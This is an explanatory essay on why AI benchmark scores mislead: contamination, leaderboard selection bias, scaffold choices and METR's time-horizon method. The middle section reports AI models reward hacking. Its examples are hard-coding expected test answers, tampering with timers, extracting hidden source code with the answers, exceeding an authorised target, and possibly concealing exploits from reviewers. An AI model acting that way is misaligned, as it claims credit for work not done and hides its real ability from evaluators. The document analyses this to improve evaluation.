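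Giving the models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and by as many as 21. It also cut the apparent progress per unit of computing power to about a sixth of what it had been. These results show that the newer models' gain was narrower than it looked. The newer models may still have been more capable, because many of them also used more computing power, and skill gained through practice is useful if people need that kind of task done.

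Practice also affects the sudden jumps discussed in the previous section. After 64,000 practice questions, models rose above chance on MMLU with about a seventeenth of the computing power they had needed before. Their progress also became much smoother, even though partial credit had not removed the jump.

Training every model on the same practice data before testing could become standard. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) shows that this makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. The method requires suitable practice data. It also requires the ability to train each model, so outsiders can rarely use it on closed frontier models.

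### Levels, rankings and trends

Whether a leak matters depends on which models it helps. Suppose three successive models would score 60%, 65% and 70% without any leak:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| All gain 8 points | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Only the second gains 10 points | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Gains grow from 0 to 5 to 10 points | 60% | 70% | 80% |

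If leaked questions or training for the test raise every model's score equally, only the level of the scores changes, but raising one model's score changes the ranking. If the gain grows over time, progress looks faster than it is, in this case twice as fast.

The GSM1k results showed that contamination or narrow practice had raised the scores of some smaller models but had almost no effect on frontier models. The trend in frontier scores was therefore about right, but smaller, cheaper models seemed to be catching up faster than they were. Evaluators who check whether a gain is lasting by looking for its spread to cheaper models should therefore use new questions for that check too.

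The best evidence that model rankings can hold on a new test comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new images from the same source and followed the original selection process. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, a drop about as large as the field's gains over five years. Yet their ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

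The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. They should have lost the most if researchers had merely tuned their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest ones. The lower scores were therefore compatible with real progress. This is less reassuring for language models, because their training data may contain the answers, whereas the main risk with ImageNet was repeated tuning against the same test.

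### A worked check

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 78% on a new one designed to match it. Following Recht and colleagues, the gap has three possible parts:

gap = preparation for the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance depends on the number of questions. With equally long tests, the 95% ranges for the 12-point gap are:

| Questions in each test | Range for the true gap |
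|---|---|
| 50 | −2 to 26 points |
| 100 | 2 to 22 points |
| 1,000 | 9 to 15 points |

A model might score 90% on a test's original questions and 78% on new ones. Chance alone could explain this gap if each set had 50 questions, but not if each had 1,000. Even then, the new questions might be harder. On the logistic scale from the previous section, a 0.93-unit increase in difficulty would lower a score from 90% to 78% without any leak.

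An evaluator can measure the difference in difficulty by giving both tests to people, or to models trained before the old test existed. Suppose these older models score 50% on the old test and 42% on the new one. The new questions are then about 0.32 log-odds units harder, and a model that scores 78% on them should score about 83% on the old test. Difficulty therefore accounts for 5 of the 12 points, leaving 7 to attribute to preparation.

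The model would need to have memorised about 41% of the test to rise from 83% to 90% through memorisation alone, according to the formula for memorised answers. A leak the size of the one Reddy flagged in MMLU would add only about 2 points. Unless the model can recite many of the old questions or solutions, practice on similar ones probably explains part of the gain.

The 12-point gap doesn't show whether the model is better than its predecessor, so the evaluator also has to run the predecessor on both tests. If the predecessor scored 80% on the old test and 64% on the new one, the improvement holds on new questions. If it scored 80% and 77%, almost all of the ten-point jump on the old test was temporary.

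## Selective reporting, favourable setups and exploited graders

Even without leaked questions or practice for the test, a developer can raise a reported score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. An evaluator can choose tools and settings that suit one model. A model can also find a way to get points for work it has not done.

### Ranking chatbots by votes

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports and online games also use to rank players:

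chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

This is the logistic curve from the section on ceilings, with an opponent in place of a task. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. The method accounts for opponents' strength, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs.

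*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and found that private testing broke this assumption. LMArena let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, Google had 10 and academic labs had none. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

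### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits several equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score differs from the true level by chance, so the highest one is probably too high. On average:

published score = true score + c × standard error

The value of c depends only on the number of variants. The last column below uses a standard error of 11 points, which matches the margin of about ±21 points that Singh and colleagues report for Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model.

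| Variants tested | c | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 points |

A 22-point lead raises the expected share of wins only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Identical models can easily differ by that much, so picking the higher score is misleading.

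Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. If the true differences between variants are as large as the standard error, the best of 27 will on average score 31 points above the family's average, and about half of that lead will be real. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

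The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The researchers also could not see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained.

### Llama 4 and the operator's reply

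In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because the model seemed worse than others ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests between models, added the released version to the site and changed its policies.

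More votes would not have corrected this error, because visitors may well have preferred the customised version. Its high score was a fair measurement, but customers could not get that version.

LMArena rejected the conclusions of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement on X quoted by the news site The Decoder, LMArena wrote that the rankings reflect millions of real preferences and that helping models suit those preferences is good. It added that all developers may submit variants, though its capacity to support them is limited. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state that rule explicitly and to mark retired models, and argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive.

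That last point is correct for bias that arises by chance. If LMArena pools old and new votes, a 22-point bias of this kind falls to 11 points when the number of votes has doubled and to about 2 when it has grown tenfold. But new votes do not remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to the site's visitors.

Data from the site makes such tailoring easier. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so the gain was narrow, like the gains from practising for a test.

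Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer can have at a time, for example to three. Publishing every score would help more, because readers could then correct for selection themselves.

### Attempts and computing budget

Extra attempts can raise a score with no change in the model. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and each attempt is independent:

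chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last third half the time, five attempts at each task would raise its score from 50% to about 66%.

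The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A customer asking for a legal opinion lacks the answer key that a benchmark's grader has, so a score based on five attempts overstates what that customer will get. An attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked, so the higher score is the relevant one for that use.

The computing budget also affects scores. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails regardless of its ability, so METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* describes a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger token budgets and more attempts let frontier models solve harder tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity.

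Choosing among setups can inflate a score just as choosing among variants does. On a test of 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an evaluator who tries ten equally good scaffolds and reports the best will overstate the score by about 5 points on average. METR avoids this by choosing the scaffold on a small set of development tasks and then measuring performance on a separate, larger set.

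### ARC-AGI-3: inflated score or hidden ability?

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described in the opening section, have risen quickly. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that it did so only with an adapted setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

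The two setups differed mainly in what the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could keep only the brief notes it had chosen to write. The adapted setup preserved the reasoning and summarised older material.

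One view is that the adapted setup inflates the score. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues this about the 99.9% that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored with the adapted setup.

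OpenAI argues the opposite, that the standard setup hides ability. When it turned on both memory features for GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The score compares the number of moves the model makes with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, use the same features.

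OpenAI has the better argument if the question is what the product can do. The features contain no information about the games, and they did not raise the score by using more computing. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved under both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens. Selective reporting also explains little of the gap between the setups' scores, since ARC Prize ran the adapted setup at six levels of reasoning effort and every score fell between 96.7% and 99.9%.

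In the standard results, GPT-6 Astra unexpectedly scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), which also suggests that the setup was limiting performance. This is possibly because a model with reasoning switched off has to put its ideas in the notes, which are kept for the next move.

Calling a score inflated is more justified when someone built the setup for a single test. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems. Such a score is poor evidence of how well the underlying model would do at other work.

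Scores from different setups are still not comparable. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points. About 55 of those points remain when both models use the standard setup, which is a large gain, and the other 37 come from the change of setup.

The standard conditions have also changed somewhat. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a leading score of just 1.5%, mentions that the default prompt now explicitly invites models to carry context forward. That change could explain some of the later rise in scores on the standard setup. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features, which would make the comparison unfair if it handicapped those models more than others.

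### How models exploit graders

An automatic grader checks for signs that a model has done a task, and a model can sometimes produce those signs without doing the task. If a program has to pass ten tests, a model that finds the tests can write code that only returns the ten expected answers. If the grader measures speed, a model may tamper with the timer. Researchers call this reward hacking because training rewards models for high scores and can teach them such tricks.

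On tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model hacked the test or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). At that rate, removing those runs from the successes would lower an apparent success rate of 50% to 42% or less.

Other measured rates vary widely, partly because they count different things:

- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across seven frontier agents, 57.1% of runs exploited them. Prompts that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, and the agents often submitted exploits that they had recognised as invalid.
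- *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and kept back others that combined the same features. Frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program.

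*BAITBENCH* describes its figure as a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they can. That bound doesn't apply to ordinary benchmarks, which may not offer an easy shortcut. The *SpecBench* gap probably includes honest mistakes too, since a long program can pass simple tests and still fail when its parts have to work together. METR's figure is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores because it comes from tasks that nobody designed to encourage shortcuts.

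### Correcting for exploits

METR runs each task six times. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR normally counts an exploit as a failure.

That choice can dominate the result. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time:

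| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting exploits as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which is often wrong. For example, the model that copied published solutions on SWE-Bench Pro still solved about two-thirds of those tasks after Dan and colleagues blocked the source.

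Blocking the exploit and running the task again is therefore the best correction, though it is expensive on long tasks. An exploit can also be evidence of a different ability. A model that gains access to a hidden test suite has shown some skill at getting around software restrictions, which is relevant to cybersecurity even when the programming score is invalid.

### What a published score should disclose

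A reader can judge a score only if the publisher discloses:

- which version of the model it tested, and whether customers can use that version;
- how many variants, setups and runs it tried, and how it chose the result it published;
- the scaffold, tools, prompts, reasoning effort, number of attempts and computing budget;
- the score on a setup shared with other developers' models, if one exists;
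- the number of tasks and the margin of error;
- how it looked for exploits, how many it found and what the score would be if it treated them differently.

ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results for both setups, and its report on GPT-6 Astra includes the cost of every run. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are similarly useful, because the gap between them shows how uncertain the result is.

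### Which effects fade

The part of selection bias that comes from chance shrinks as votes accumulate. It also grows slowly with the number of variants, since going from 27 to 100 adds only half a standard error. A developer that tests 27 variants of every new model gets the same boost each time, which raises its scores but not their rate of improvement. The effect on rankings can still grow if the leading models' scores move closer together, because a boost of a few points then moves a model up more places.

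A better setup also gives a one-time increase in scores. The first model tested with it seems to improve sharply, but later models tested the same way get no further advantage from it. If evaluators keep adding tools and increasing budgets, however, the repeated increases can look like a trend in the models themselves. Running an older model on the new setup shows how much of the rise came from the setup.

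It is harder to predict how the problem of exploited graders will change as models improve. Smaller models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which suggests that the problem will shrink. But the gap also grew with task length, and evaluators need longer tasks to challenge better models.

The newest models seem to exploit tests less often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. OpenAI built a related test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

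A lower detected rate could also mean that models have become better at hiding what they do. METR raised this possibility in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Evaluators can test for it by mixing known exploits into the runs they review. If reviewers catch 80% of the known exploits and flag real ones in 8% of the other runs, the true rate is probably nearer 10%. This correction fails if models invent exploits that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

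## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Percentage scores cannot rise above 100 and, as Lewis argues, rarely show how much better one model is than another. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, instead measures models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. METR's chart of time horizons by model release date became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is advancing quickly.

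### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR calculates the horizons in five steps:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. They range from about a second of human work to just under 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Tasks without a reliable time get an expert's estimate.
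3. Each model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, and plots them against the model's release date.

The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The full curve looks like this:

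| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1.2, it would be about 27 minutes, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

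METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project. It likens them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do eight hours of that employee's work.

### Three estimates of the doubling time

METR's original analysis found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Two later versions of the test gave shorter doubling times:

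| Analysis | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Revised suite, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Longer TH2 tasks, November 2026 | | 3.6 months |

The estimated doubling time fell from 7 months to 4.3 partly because the trend starts later and partly because the suite includes new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the original suite already gave a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. The later start therefore explains about half of the fall from 196 days to 131, and the new tasks explain the rest.

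METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also changed its testing software at the same time, but that made little difference.

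The November figure is between the two January figures, so it is not evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. The next section examines whether the speed-up since 2024 is an artefact of the measurements.

### How the early forecasts fared

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The table below projects that figure forward using two doubling times and compares the projections with METR's later estimates for three Claude models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

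| Model | Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 6.3 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Mythos Preview | 13.4 | 3.8 hours | 8.7 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The seven-month trend was too slow, falling below the whole interval for all three models. METR had already noted in its original paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. The 4.3-month trend stays within the intervals, but it is close to the bottom for the two newer models. Opus 4.5 is not a fair test of this trend because METR used that model to calculate it.

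Individual forecasters erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2.3 hours on the task suite METR was then using.

Five months later, the error was in the opposite direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a mid-January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. Cotra, who works at METR, no longer thought it likely that models would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December.

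### The top of the suite

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, including plenty that the model fails. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than that, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

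METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that interval is extrapolated from the fitted curve. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May, was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates also depend on how METR treats runs in which a model exploits the grader, which led to three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

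Adding long tasks narrows the intervals. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the revised one. But METR has measured human times for only five of the revised suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The original suite had 14 tasks of that length, six of them with measured times.

### How much the hours depend on the analysis

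Alexander Barry tested how far the results depend on METR's choices in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most of the changes shortened the horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6 was affected most, because it was closest to the limit of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit other reasonable curves | up to 35% shorter |
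| Use only unpublished tasks | 40% shorter (7.2 hours) |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | about 10% to 15% shorter |
| Correct for random errors in human times | roughly 25% to 40% shorter |
| Use only unpublished tasks and correct for errors | about 5.3 hours |

The fitted curve can give a model a shorter time horizon even when its results improve. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

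Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, on which the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. This moves the 50% point towards longer tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, and the 80% point towards shorter ones. Excluding those failures nearly doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

Barry found little sign that contamination caused the drop on unpublished tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems in which the model has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 is generally good at such work, Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no memorised answers. The result still shows that a handful of tasks can move the horizon by several hours.

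Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks recorded as the longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. The size of the correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

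An error in the opposite direction arises because METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in four hours and three others give up after six, the recorded length is four hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

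The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the growth rate would be the same. Errors that affect only long tasks can change the doubling time more. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon grew from one hour to 12 in 11.4 months, doubling every 3.2 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours and the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right, the doubling time was 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short compared with those for easier tasks, but the available data are not enough to test this.

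### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and they related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve.

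Tasks that take 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to METR's straight line. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on groups of tasks they had not used to fit it. It predicted success better than their version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the re-analysis barely changes the recent horizons.

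Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the horizons METR had published (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Ability in the re-analysis corresponds to the logarithm of METR's horizon, so when horizons double at regular intervals, ability rises by equal steps. Exponential growth in the horizon, which is measured in human time, therefore need not mean that each new model improves on the last by more than its predecessor did. The relationship could also flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day, and nobody would know until METR had tested enough of them.

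### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

During 2026 METR increasingly had to assess new models without estimating a time horizon. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It also misread some subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

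Once the suite was too easy, METR depended more on the company it was assessing. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, which gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and one of conceptual reasoning. In November it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, again relying partly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

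In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart on 20 November. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. With these TH2 tasks, the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months. Extending the suite deals with the shortage of tasks that models fail, but it makes the results depend more on estimated human times, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test.

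The update also included open-ended tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

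Models may be weak on judgement because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and much of mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

However, two tasks are a small sample of judgement. People also find it hard to design useful new tests, so the complete failure on the test-design task would be more informative alongside the share of human designs that METR's staff find useful. The philosophy task is better evidence of a gap because it has a human comparison. Neither result shows how fast judgement is improving. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to tasks with checkable answers, and there is no equivalent figure for tasks without them.

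### Other kinds of work and higher reliability

METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test checks it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on companies' own work are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

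In some domains, human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own study of tasks that involve understanding video, where human time correlated only weakly with the models' success. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a horizon in such cases, but users can learn very little from it about which tasks the model can do.

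Mathematical puzzles give a more favourable result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to online problems that combine mathematics and programming. It also tried a different curve, in which a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a person needs. The two approaches ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the choice of people, problems and attempts.

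A common objection to the 50% horizon is that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. In the worked example, it is an hour at 50%, 12 minutes at 80% and 18 seconds at 99%. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%.

METR replies that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. Because the 50% and 80% trends are similar, it expects the same of trends at higher success rates. This is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, but it does not help a user who needs to know which tasks a model can do almost without fail. The 80% figure is also sensitive to the failures on very easy tasks that Barry examined.

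A model with a 50% success rate also tends to solve some tasks consistently and fail others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. GPT-5's results fit this pattern, with many tasks it always solved and many it never did. A user who can identify the tasks a model solves consistently may get much better reliability than 50%.

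### Which claims hold up

Time horizons on software tasks have clearly risen. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The lower bound of Opus 4.6's interval is about 46 times GPT-4's upper bound. None of the corrections in the two re-analyses of the human times comes close to closing that gap.

The ranking of models is reliable when their results are far apart and less reliable when they are close. On the revised suite, GPT-5's interval runs from about 2 to 8 hours and Opus 4.5's from about 3 to 12. This overlap makes their order look more uncertain than it is, because both models attempted the same tasks and many errors in the human completion times affect them equally. But the choice of tasks can favour one model, as RE-Bench favoured Opus 4.6.

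The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths in hours, at least for tasks that a program can mark. Errors in human completion times barely change it. The choice of tasks and starting date matters more, and estimates of the doubling time for recent years range from about three months to a little over four. The lengths in hours are the weakest part of the method. For Opus 4.6, the choices Barry examined gave estimates from about 5 to 12 hours, and the statistical intervals are much wider than that range.

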